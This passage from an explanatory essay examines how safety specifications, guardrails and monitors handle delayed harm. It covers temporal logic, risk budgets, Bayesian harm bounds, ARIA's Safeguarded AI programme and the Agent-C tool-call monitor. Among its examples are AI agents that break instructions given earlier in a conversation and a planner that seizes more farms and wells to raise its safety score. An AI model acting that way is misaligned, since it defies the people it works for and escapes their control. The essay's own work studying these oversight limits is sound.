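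Both numbers are hard to calculate. According to the same paper, exact methods for the diameter take more than quadratic time in the number of positions, and the recurrence diameter is NP-hard to compute, which means nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Forty yes-or-no facts give about a trillion positions, and the square of that is about 10²⁴. If a computer can list every position, it is quicker to visit them all and look for a poisoning than to calculate the diameter first. Thresholds are mainly useful where someone can find a good bound another way.

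*Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* (2012) notes that every formula of ordinary temporal logic has a completeness threshold on a finite model. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* describes how Clarke and colleagues obtain one by combining the system with a Büchi automaton that accepts the formula's violations, then taking the recurrence diameter of the combination. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) nevertheless calls computing a threshold in general an open problem. It gives a bound for a special class of systems, whose behaviour settles into a repeating cycle. For any formula, this bound is the number of steps before the cycle begins plus the length of the cycle.

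If a model has infinitely many positions, there may be no threshold. Suppose a pollutant moves towards the wells at a constant speed, and chemists know only that the speed is greater than zero. For any window, some allowed speed brings the pollutant to the wells after the window ends. Engineers can make the model finite by dividing the ground into, say, 50 cells and letting the pollutant stay put or move one cell each year. The wells are then at most 49 steps away. But this model also allows the pollutant to arrive in 49 years when the true speed might bring it there in 500, so engineers can use it to establish that a poisoning is possible, but not to learn much about the date.

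### Reachable is not the same as likely

Completeness thresholds don't carry over to probabilities. Suppose a model has only two positions, "clean" and "poisoned", and a 1% chance each year of moving from the first to the second. Its diameter is 1, so a one-step search is enough to establish that poisoning is possible.

The *probability* of a poisoning keeps growing, however. It is 1% after one year, 9.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, and in the long run a poisoning is certain. If a regulator tolerates a risk of up to 10%, this aquifer passes with a 10-year window and fails with an 11-year one. The regulator could not have worked out where to stop from the map of positions, because the map contains no probabilities.

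### Letting later harm count for less

A window counts an event in year T but ignores the same event in year T + 1. *Discounting* instead reduces an event's weight gradually the later it happens. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor and colleagues, 2014) adds this to temporal logic by giving formulas a value between 0 and 1 instead of making them true or false. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, "engineers eventually restore the supply" has the value 0.9ᵗ if they first restore it in year t, and 0 if they never do.

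"Never c" (G¬c) is the negation of "eventually c", so its discounted version has the value 1 − 0.9ᵗ, where t is the year of the first poisoning.

| First mass poisoning | Value of "never" |
|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 0.65 |
| Year 23 | 0.91 |
| Year 44 | 0.99 |
| Never | 1 |

The coolant trace thus scores 0.91 out of 1 on a requirement that nobody is ever poisoned, and it passes if the authority accepts any value of at least 0.9. Each acceptance threshold below 1 turns the discounted formula back into an ordinary window. A threshold of 0.9 accepts exactly the traces with no poisoning through year 21, and a threshold of 0.99 accepts exactly those with none through year 43. The discounted formula is equivalent to G¬c only when the threshold is 1.

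The same effect lets a program check discounted formulas. Events beyond some point carry too little weight to move the value across the threshold, so the program needs to distinguish only finitely many cases. For exponential discounting, *Discounting in LTL* proves that model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL.

This logic also gives the same value to one poisoning in year 23 and to a poisoning every year from year 23 onwards, because it doesn't add up discounted events. A discounted sum would give the endless series ten times the weight of the single poisoning, although both would still weigh little compared with the same events starting in year 0.

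Discounting makes much more sense for promises than for prohibitions. In *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains AI agents on temporal-logic tasks, a requirement is worth less the longer a system takes to satisfy it. Applied to a repair, discounting rewards speed, but applied to a prohibition, it reduces the penalty for harm that comes later. *Discounting in LTL* keeps the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones, so a specification can require G¬c in full and discount only the repair after an accident that happens anyway. Restoring the supply after one year then scores 0.9, and restoring it after seven years scores 0.48.

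### A deadline that nobody has to name

Another way to soften a time limit is to require that some limit exist without specifying its value. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) explains that ordinary temporal logic can require that something eventually happen but can't require that the wait be bounded. PROMPT-LTL adds an operator that can, *prompt eventually*, written F_P. *Prompt Delay* (2016) defines F_P r to hold with bound k if r happens within the next k steps. A system satisfies the formula if a single k works for all its traces.

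In the one-batch model, at most one poisoning follows the release, so "poisoning eventually stops for good" is true on every trace. It isn't *promptly* true, because the planner may delay the release as long as it likes, to year 400 or year 4,000, and no single k covers every possible date.

PROMPT-LTL has no corresponding operator for "never". *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) notes that the logic disallows negation, so nobody can turn "prompt eventually" into a bounded "always". Such an operator would be of little use. "Prompt eventually" requires some upper limit on a wait, but a bounded "always" would require almost nothing, because any system without a poisoning in year 0 would satisfy "no mass poisoning for some unspecified number of years" with a bound of zero.

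Inspectors can't enforce even a promise if it leaves out the time limit. Suppose the operator must restore the supply within some fixed time k after every poisoning, but the requirement doesn't give a number for k. If the first repair takes one year, the second two, the third three and so on forever, the operator violates the requirement. But after any finite number of repairs, the operator can say that k is larger than the longest wait so far, and no record can disprove this.

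The operator may also be unable to make such a promise alone. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness* points out that nobody can in general guarantee promptness if a scheduler can delay a process without limit. Its results therefore assume bounded fairness, which limits how long a process may have to wait for its turn. If the cleanup depends on a contractor who can keep postponing the work, the operator needs a deadline from the contractor before making the promise.

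## Does a probability bound remove the need for a window?

A specification can tolerate a small chance of failure instead of giving late harm less weight. The requirement becomes "with probability at least 1 − δ, mass poisoning never happens", where δ might be 10%. It has no end date, so a poisoning in year 400 counts as much as one in year 23. A planner can meet this requirement only if the yearly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. A record of years without a poisoning, however long, cannot by itself establish that the risk is falling that fast.

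### Probabilities on a tree of histories

A single trace either contains a poisoning or doesn't, so a requirement about probabilities must describe many possible histories at once. In *Probably Safe or Live*, Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014) therefore define a property of a probabilistic system as a set of trees. The root of each tree is the starting state, and each branch leads to a possible next state with a given probability. A tree cut off at a finite depth takes the place of a prefix. With that change, the definitions of safety and liveness carry over, as does Alpern and Schneider's decomposition.

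"The probability of a mass poisoning is at most 10%" is a safety property. If the total probability exceeds 10%, then the probability of a poisoning within some finite number of years already exceeds 10%, and nothing later can reduce it. With a yearly risk of 1%, it passes 10% within eleven years. "Engineers eventually restore the supply with probability at least 90%" is a liveness property, because any finite-depth tree of possible outcomes can be extended with a restoration on every branch.

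Whether a finite-depth tree can prove a violation depends on how the bound is worded. Katoen and colleagues describe a system that, at each step, stays in its initial state with probability 0.2, moves to state b with probability 0.4, or moves to state c with probability 0.4. Once in b or c, it remains there. It reaches b with probability 0.4 + 0.08 + 0.016 + … = 0.5. This violates the bound "below 0.5", but the sum is less than 0.5 at every finite depth, so no finite-depth tree proves the violation. "There is some chance that nobody is ever poisoned" has the same defect, since it means that the probability of a poisoning is below 1.

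Inspectors see only one path through the tree. A poisoning in year 23 refutes G¬c, but it doesn't refute "at most 10%", because the town may have been unlucky, and a century without a poisoning doesn't confirm the bound either. The new requirement has bad prefixes in the sense of Katoen and colleagues, but finding them requires a probabilistic model.

### Requirements with a numerical value

Henzinger and colleagues classify quantities using claims of the form "the value is at least v". A quantity is safe if every false claim of this form can be refuted by a finite record. One of their examples is the shortest response time, which for the coolant could be the shortest time from a poisoning to a restoration. If the operator claims that restoration always takes at least five years, a single restoration three years after a poisoning refutes the claim.

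The *average* response time is a liveness property in their sense. Later repairs can move the long-run average to any value, whatever has happened so far, so no record can refute a claim about it in either direction. The same is true of the long-run share of years with a mass poisoning. If a regulator tries to make a probability observable by requiring "in the long run, at most one year in a thousand", no inspector can ever find a violation.

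For some quantities, records can give upper and lower bounds as tight as we like. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) proved in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* that, for values on an ordinary numerical scale, these are exactly the uniformly continuous quantities, whose value is settled to within any given tolerance after a fixed number of years. Such quantities therefore have a built-in soft window, like the discounted version of "never".

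### How yearly risks add up

The *hazard* of a year is the probability that a poisoning happens in that year, given that none has happened before. If the hazard is a constant p, the probability of getting through n years without a poisoning is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Hazard per year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 0 |

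With δ = 10%, the larger hazard reaches the bound after 105 years and the smaller one after about 10,500. Making the planner a hundred times safer makes the usable window a hundred times longer but doesn't remove it. As a real example, Dalrymple and colleagues cite a failure rate of less than 0.4% per decade for modern bridges, compared with about 25% in the 1870s. At a constant 0.4% per decade, a third of the bridges would still fail within a thousand years.

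*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75%, which it takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, corresponds to H ≈ 1.39. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same 75%, but counts hazard only during the "takeoff", the period of rapid progress up to AI that outperforms top experts. Its probability estimate therefore has a window, because it assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If a hazard of even 0.1% a year continued forever afterwards, the eventual probability of catastrophe would be 100%.

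Hazards need not be constant. Suppose the risks p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are independent and all below 1. Survival for ever then has positive probability exactly when their sum is finite:

- **If the sum is infinite**, survival is impossible in the long run. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the probability of surviving n years is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which goes to zero.
- **If the sum is finite**, the risks after some year N add up to less than one half, so the chance of a poisoning after year N is also less than one half. The chance of surviving until year N is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Both chances of survival are positive, and so is their product.

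The probability of surviving forever can be zero even if the yearly risk falls towards zero. If the risk in year t is 1/(t + 1), the probability of surviving n years is ½ × ⅔ × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which is 1% after 99 years. If the risk falls faster, as 1/(t + 1)², the probability is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which always stays above one half.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, proved that even without independence, a violation is certain in the long run if the hazard at each step t is at least εₜ, whatever has happened so far, and the εₜ have an infinite sum. They were studying AI agents that overlook instructions from much earlier in a conversation, such as a rule to ask before deleting emails. In 11.5% of their matched pairs of runs, GPT-5.5 obeyed a rule when the latest request repeated it but broke the same rule when it appeared only in the earlier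 history.

### A risk budget that never runs out

A planner can spread a total allowance of δ over infinitely many years by limiting the hazard in year t to

pₜ = δ / (t(t + 1))

where year 1 is the first year with any risk. Since 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1), almost everything cancels when the terms are added. The total through year n is δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which approaches δ but never reaches it. The probability of at least one poisoning is at most the sum of the yearly limits, whether or not the years are independent. For δ = 10%:

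| Year | Permitted risk in that year | Total permitted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 60 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,100 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1 in 101,000 | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,010,000 | 9.99% |

A failure allowance can't be divided into equal positive shares over infinitely many steps. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating and regulating AI risk, divides an allowance δ equally among three components of risk and T future steps, so each component gets δ/(3T) at each step. That works for any finite T, but the shares shrink to zero as T grows.

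*CENTRY* also requires each estimated risk to stay below its share by a margin that covers the estimation error. With the endless schedule, a fixed margin eventually blocks every plan. If the margin is 1 in 10,000 and δ is 10%, the share falls below the margin in year 32, and from then on even a plan with an estimated risk of zero fails.

Some real hazards might fall fast enough to keep the total risk bounded. If the additive decays in the ground and the risk from a single release starts at 5% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 10%. But a planner that orders a similar release every year starts a new series each time. In a finite model with fixed probabilities, the system has a positive probability of surviving forever only if it can reach a set of positions that it never leaves and in which poisoning is impossible. Proving the probability bound then requires the same kind of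 invariant as proving G¬c, though the system may now miss the safe set with a small probability.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a year of safety research at full speed multiplies the hazard by about 0.36. If developers stopped making AI more capable but continued this research forever, the total remaining hazard would equal about twelve months at the initial rate. The total is finite because the model assumes that research keeps reducing the hazard by the same proportion each year. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

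### When the world model may be wrong

A proof relative to a world model has a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that covers n steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. They conclude that a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and 23 yearly steps, the bound is 97.7%. With the same ε and daily steps over the same 23 years, it is about 0.02%, so an error rate means little without the length of a step. For an endless requirement the bound is zero, so the proof no longer provides any assurance. A poisoning still isn't certain, because people may stay safe even where the model is wrong.

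The remedy is again a finite sum. If the chance of a model error in step t is at most εₜ, and the εₜ over all steps sum to at most δ, then a proof of G¬c in the model implies that G¬c holds in the real world with probability at least 1 − δ, with no end date. But it is hard to see why model errors should become rarer over time. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

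Some doubts, however, arise only once. A 5% chance that the chemists are wrong about a fixed chemical reaction reduces assurance by 5% whether the requirement covers 30 years or all time. But someone could bring in a new chemical in any year, so that doubt recurs annually. Engineers can remove some of the recurring doubts by making the model allow more histories, but they can then prove fewer properties.

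### A bound on the risk of each action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a bound that holds even though nobody knows which world model is right. Their AI system has a list of theories, each of which predicts observations and the probability of harm. It gives each theory a *prior* probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Harm is a yes-or-no event Hₜ for the action under consideration at time t. The method leaves open what counts as harm, but in the simplest example Hₜ means that the next state is harmful.

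The bound applies to the probability of Hₜ according to the true theory. The system ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A guardrail blocks the action if the highest risk that any remaining theory assigns to the action exceeds a threshold C.

Suppose there are three theories about the coolant additive:

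| Theory | Current probability | Chance that a release leads to a poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks down harmlessly | 90% | 0.01% |
| A little of it reaches the wells | 9% | 1% |
| It turns into a strong poison | 1% | 80% |

The average risk is 0.9%, which would pass a 1% threshold. With α = 0.4%, the system keeps all three theories, so the guardrail uses the 80% figure and blocks the release.

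Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this highest figure is never below the true risk, for any action at any time. For example, if the true theory has a prior of at least 10% and δ is 5%, an α below 0.5% is small enough.

The guarantee covers all times because of *Ville's inequality*. Let Wₜ be 1 divided by the probability that the system assigns to the true theory at time t. When the true theory generates the observations, Wₜ doesn't increase on average. Since Wₜ is also never negative, Ville's inequality applies, and the probability that Wₜ ever reaches λ is at most W₀/λ. Setting λ = W₀/δ shows that the probability of the true theory ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare Wₜ to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price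 had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by waiting for that rise and then selling. In the example, there is therefore a probability of at least 95% that the true theory stays at 0.5% or more for ever and the system never drops it. Because δ limits the probability of failure over all times together, it doesn't have to be divided among the years.

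The true theory must be among those considered, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. The system becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. Likewise, if every theory about the additive omits its path through the air to the reservoir, no choice of α will add that path.

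The guardrail can block a release that would first cause illness in year 23, but only if Hₜ includes what happens in that year. If two theories predict the same water samples until then, the samples don't change the ratio of their probabilities. Clean samples therefore give the system no reason to prefer the harmless theory to the dangerous one, and the guardrail keeps blocking the release, perhaps unnecessarily. If Hₜ refers only to the next state, the guardrail allows the release, because all the theories predict that nobody will fall ill next year.

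### From each action to all actions

The bound always holds, but it limits the risk of each action separately. With a fixed threshold C, the planner may take a risk of C every year, and the sum of these risks grows without limit.

An experiment by Bengio and colleagues showed this. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps and died if a reward was too high. The researchers gave one of the guardrails the true theory, so its risk estimates were exact. With a threshold of 0.1, agents using it still died often. They point out that a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of death overall.

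Three changes would turn the bound on each action into a bound on all of them together:

- The threshold has to fall over time, for example as Cₜ = η/(t(t + 1)), where η is a second risk allowance.
- Hₜ has to mean "this action *ever* leads to a mass poisoning", so that the release in year 0 counts against the budget even though the harm comes in year 23.
- Some option must always be under the threshold. In the experiment, the episode ended if the guardrail blocked every action, but an aquifer's history goes on, so "do nothing" has to pass the test as well.

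The probability that any of the planner's actions ever leads to a poisoning is then at most δ + η. The bound fails at some time with probability at most δ, and if it never fails, the risks of the permitted actions add up to at most η. If δ and η are both 5%, the probability of a poisoning is at most 10% over all time.

Ever stricter thresholds are hard to pass. Suppose the system keeps a theory on which every option, including doing nothing, has a one-in-a-million risk of harm each year. With η = 5%, the threshold falls below this risk in year 224, and the guardrail then blocks every option. The 223 years without harm are only weak evidence against the theory, which gives such a record a probability of 99.98%.

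### What a clean record can establish

A clean record lowers the plausible hazard too slowly to meet the endless schedule. After n clean years, a hazard of 1/n per year is still quite plausible, because it would produce such a record with a probability of about 37%. A hundred clean years rule out annual hazards above roughly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but with δ = 10% the schedule by then permits only about 1 in 100,000. In general, the smallest hazard that n clean years can rule out is on the order of 1/n, while the schedule requires a hazard of around δ/n².

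Tests of AI agents have the same limitation. Shen and colleagues added a check before each of the agent's actions and then saw no violations of the kind they were studying with GPT-5.5 in 515 runs (five repetitions of 103 cases). Even if the runs were independent, an agent with a violation rate of 0.5% would show no violations in that many runs about 8% of the time, and would be almost certain to commit one within the next thousand opportunities.

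Bayesian reasoning doesn't avoid the problem, but it shows that confidence in "never" would have to come from the observer's prior. Suppose the yearly hazard is constant and an observer initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the risk in year t after an unbroken clean record is 1/(t + 1). These are the same risks as in the earlier example, so the probability of surviving forever is zero.

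If the observer instead gives a 50% prior probability to a hazard of exactly zero, 99 clean years raise the probability of "never" to 99%. With a prior of 1%, the same 99 years raise it to only 50%, and with a prior of zero it stays at zero. A clean record can therefore support "never" only if the observer has some other reason, such as a chemical theory, to think that a poisoning may be impossible.

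*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites earlier work showing that when a learner considers every computable theory, its confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence in the same claim about the near future typically becomes high much earlier, so it can often support a claim with a window long before it can support the same claim about all time.

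Ebtekar and Cohen get an all-time guarantee by adding trusted *mentors*, which may be people or other AI systems. They design an agent that believes enormous losses are possible, although its actual rewards are never negative. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls too low. They prove that the agent's own optimisation never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it.

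For the coolant, this makes safety depend on the mentors. A mentor who doesn't know about year 23 might order a release, after which releases are no longer new to the agent. Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the takeovers never stop, and a mentor with any fixed chance of a catastrophic mistake per takeover will almost surely make one.

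## What do AI safety proposals and agent monitors specify today?

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI sets no date after which harm stops counting, but whoever writes the specification can choose one. Monitors that check AI agents against temporal rules work with much shorter histories. In the tests of one such monitor, each history is a conversation between an agent and a customer, so it cannot include harm that occurs after the conversation.

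### What the proposal leaves to the specification

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues set aside Alpern and Schneider's strict sense of "safety" and use the word for the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour. Specifications may then use probabilistic temporal logic, counterfactual queries and hyperproperties, so "no earlier catastrophe" and "at most a 10% chance of a mass poisoning" both qualify. But violations of a safety requirement in this broader sense need not have finite bad prefixes. For example, a proof of G(c → F r), "engineers eventually restore the supply after every poisoning", could count as a safety guarantee, although no finite record could show that the operator had violated the requirement.

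The world model has to cover only future effects that are "relevant to the safety specification", so the specification determines how far into the future the model must extend. If the requirement is G¬c, "mass poisoning never happens", the model has to include the chemistry of year 23. If the requirement is "no mass poisoning through year 10", the model can omit that chemistry and still meet the condition. Nothing requires the specification to cover such late effects.

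A further rule excludes "unbounded evaluations of the world-state". The reason is that an AI system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no incentive to keep optimising. A planner told to deliver as much clean water as possible could always pump more. The rule limits the score and not the dates, as four examples show:

| | Score with an upper limit | Score without an upper limit |
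|---|---|---|
| Counts events through year 30 | 1 if nobody is poisoned by then, otherwise 0 | Litres of clean water delivered by then |
| Counts events in every year | 1 if nobody is ever poisoned, otherwise 0 | Litres of clean water ever delivered |

G¬c has a bounded score and an unlimited horizon, so the rule allows it.

An upper limit on the score doesn't always remove the pressure to optimise. If the score is the probability that nobody is ever poisoned, and an old landfill always leaves some risk, the score never reaches its limit of 1. The planner can keep raising it by taking control of one more farm or well. Dalrymple and colleagues present the upper limit only as a minimum condition. A pass mark, such as "at least 90%", works better because a plan that has passed gains nothing from further control.

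### Is there a horizon in the formal definition?

An appendix to the same paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system more formally. It has four parts:

- A **policy** takes the sequence of past observations and actions and gives probabilities for the next action.
- A **world model** takes the current state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state.
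- A **specification** assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model.
- A **verifier** computes or estimates that number, and the result has to lie in a permissible set.

None of the parts sets a final year. The only time variable measures computing time, for verifiers whose estimates improve the longer they run. Since engineers can apply a one-step world model as often as they like, the horizon depends entirely on the specification. Both "the probability that nobody is poisoned through year 10" and "the probability that nobody is ever poisoned" are valid specifications. For a planner that is certain to order the release and never cleans up, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0. Someone who hears only that the planner is "guaranteed safe" can't tell which one the verifier computed.

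An analysis can also miss late harm without anyone choosing a date. In this definition, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state in every year before the poisoning in year 23 must include its cause. The yearly records in the coolant example are not enough, because the record for year 8 contains no letters, just like that of a town where nobody released anything. The state must also include the additive in the ground, or at least the number of years since the release.

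Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a more abstract state space can make verification easier but predictions less accurate. Suppose an engineer removes the additive from the state after year 2, because nothing measurable happens for several years. The smaller model no longer predicts the poisoning, so a verifier could prove G¬c for all time. The proof would be correct relative to the model, even though the poisoning would still happen in reality.

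Comparing a history with a baseline also requires matching the chance events in the two histories, which a one-step model doesn't do. One remedy is to put the chance events into the starting state, for example by randomly choosing in year 0 the year when the landfill will leak. Two runs from that state then differ only because of what the planner does.

The limited deployments that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest don't set a horizon either. A shorter deployment reduces the number of decisions a verifier must check, but not how far into the future it must check the effects of each one. A planner that runs for a single day can still order the release, and the poisoning happens 23 years after engineers switch the planner off.

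### Requirements that a machine can break only by acting

Many of the paper's near-term examples avoid this difficulty. They include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Any violation of these requirements occurs at the moment the machine does something they forbid.

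In DNA screening, this moves the problem of delay to the people who decide which sequences are dangerous. The system must reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals. A monitor can enforce this rule, like G¬a ("the planner never orders a release"), because the machine can decline the order. Illness may still take years to develop, but only the people who classify the sequences have to account for that delay.

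In another example, the delay remains part of the requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system proposing ways to alter the climate that verifiably stabilise it without damaging ecosystems, but they do not specify a time period. Engineers would have to decide whether to prove stability for thirty years, three hundred years or for ever, and their climate model would have to be sound for that long.

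### Can the models reach that far?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that engineers would have to simulate years of a new virus's effects on a human body to find out whether it is harmful. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The engineers would also need detailed measurements of the body's initial state, which nobody has and the critics don't expect soon.

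Defenders of the approach reply that a model can be correct without being exact. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and establish that no pair lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating the illness. The check would be sound but not transparent, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

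This is a strong reply for delayed harm. Entry into a cell comes before the illness, whether the illness takes three days or thirty years, so ruling out entry covers every latency. Similarly, if chemists prove that neither the coolant additive nor anything it turns into can pass through the clay above the aquifer, they don't need to know what would happen to the town in year 23.

The method requires a complete list of first steps. The critics mention that DNA could also cause harm if someone used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert it directly into human cells. A check on how viruses enter cells does not cover that route, just as a proof about the clay does not cover additive that evaporates and reaches a reservoir with the rain.

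People are harder to model than proteins, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists a set of possible human behaviours and the verifier checks the requirement for each of them. Some critics think such a model is either unsound or too permissive for anyone to prove anything useful with it. Long horizons strengthen their case, because over 23 years people in the town may drill new wells, break the seal on the landfill or buy another chemical. If the model allows all of this, the verifier rejects every plan, but leaving some of it out makes the guarantee depend on people not doing those things.

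The approach's defenders concede part of the point. They recommend it for fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They don't recommend it for chatbots or for cases where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans very reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for such plans, it is predictable enough for accurate world models. This is persuasive for harm that an AI system plans, but not for side effects, because the planner can poison the town in year 23 without being able to predict that it will.

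Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it helps an auditor check whether the engineers considered the rain, but stating an assumption that covers 23 years doesn't make it easier to test.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, has turned the proposal into a £59 million research programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which a "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only if there was a checkable proof that it met its specification.

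The plan is more explicit about time than the earlier paper. The typical claim to prove is that if condition A is true at time t₀, then the probability that condition B is true at time t₁ lies within certain bounds. For example, if workers have cleaned up by year 5, the probability that anyone has been poisoned by year 30 is at most 1%. In its section on training AI controllers, the plan specifies "finite-horizon safety guarantees" and a backup controller that takes over when verification fails.

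One sample specification limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This requires matched histories and an inaction baseline, which has drawbacks for a planner already running a water plant. Dalrymple also wanted specifications to focus on harm from within the system. The landfill would then matter less, but the planner's own release would still count, however late its effects appeared.

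Not every proof method in the plan needs a second date. One of them, the *barrier certificate*, assigns a number to each position in the model. In the version for probabilistic systems, the numbers meet three conditions:

1. No number is negative.
2. The number is at least 1 wherever the harm is happening.
3. From every position, the average of the numbers one step later is no higher than the current number.

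By Ville's inequality, the probability that the harm *ever* happens is then at most the number at the starting position.

Suppose the factory made a single batch of the additive, the planner always orders a cleanup straight after the release, and the cleanup fails with probability 5%. These numbers meet the conditions:

| Position | Number |
|---|---|
| Batch not yet released | 0.05 |
| Released, cleanup under way | 0.05 |
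| Cleanup succeeded | 0 |
| Cleanup failed, nobody ill yet | 1 |
| Mass poisoning | 1 |

From "cleanup under way", the average one step later is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, as required. The probability of a mass poisoning is therefore at most 5% over all time. The verifier checks only one step ahead from each position. It doesn't need the latency, which could be 23 years or 23,000, because the number is already 1 when the cleanup fails. But if the planner could obtain a second batch, the number would rise from 0 after the first cleanup to 0.05 at the next release, invalidating the certificate.

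ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. A *supermartingale* is a quantity that doesn't increase on average. This work may be one of the more useful parts of the programme for late harm.

The rest of the programme has changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said ARIA had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper because general AI models had improved faster than expected and many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications but let existing projects finish.

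Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, from May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses initially on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. The new thesis still aims for specifications in probabilistic temporal logic and limits on harm relative to doing nothing, and it doesn't restrict them to a finite horizon. The funding call on the latest version of ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system.

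ARIA gave the pace of AI progress as its reason for the change, not any difficulty with long horizons. Still, the new applications mostly involve violations that are immediately apparent. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of, for example, a power grid or water system. "No unauthenticated message gets through" is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefixes end with a message that the firewall could have blocked. The firewall would still satisfy this property if it let through an authorised engineer's properly authenticated order to release the additive.

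### Agent-C: rules about the order of actions

Monitors for AI agents enforce similar rules. These agents are language models that can call *tools*, such as a program that looks up an order or issues a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before it runs.

Agent-C's trace lists tool calls with their inputs and outputs, along with information about the state of the tools, such as the contents of a shop's database. Developers write rules in a small language with words such as "before", "after", "for all" and "exists". One rule requires that before the agent opens an order, it has successfully looked up the customer's identity and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether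 a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

When the language model starts to write a tool call, Agent-C checks whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the model try again until it produces an acceptable call or runs out of attempts. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back and change a single argument. Providers of closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has those models rewrite the whole call.

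The rule about orders has the same form as "no poisoning before restoration". It is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it because its shortest bad prefixes end with a call that Agent-C can refuse. Every requirement that Agent-C enforces is a safety property, because Kamath and colleagues count an agent as compliant only if the trace satisfies the rules at every step. If a trace fails at some step, all its continuations contain the same failure, so the trace up to that step is a bad prefix.

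A promise such as "the agent eventually sends a confirmation" therefore doesn't fit directly, because the trace has no confirmation at the first step and would fail immediately. A developer could instead require that the agent never close a case before sending the confirmation. That rule is enforceable, but an agent can satisfy it by leaving every case open.

### How Agent-C performed

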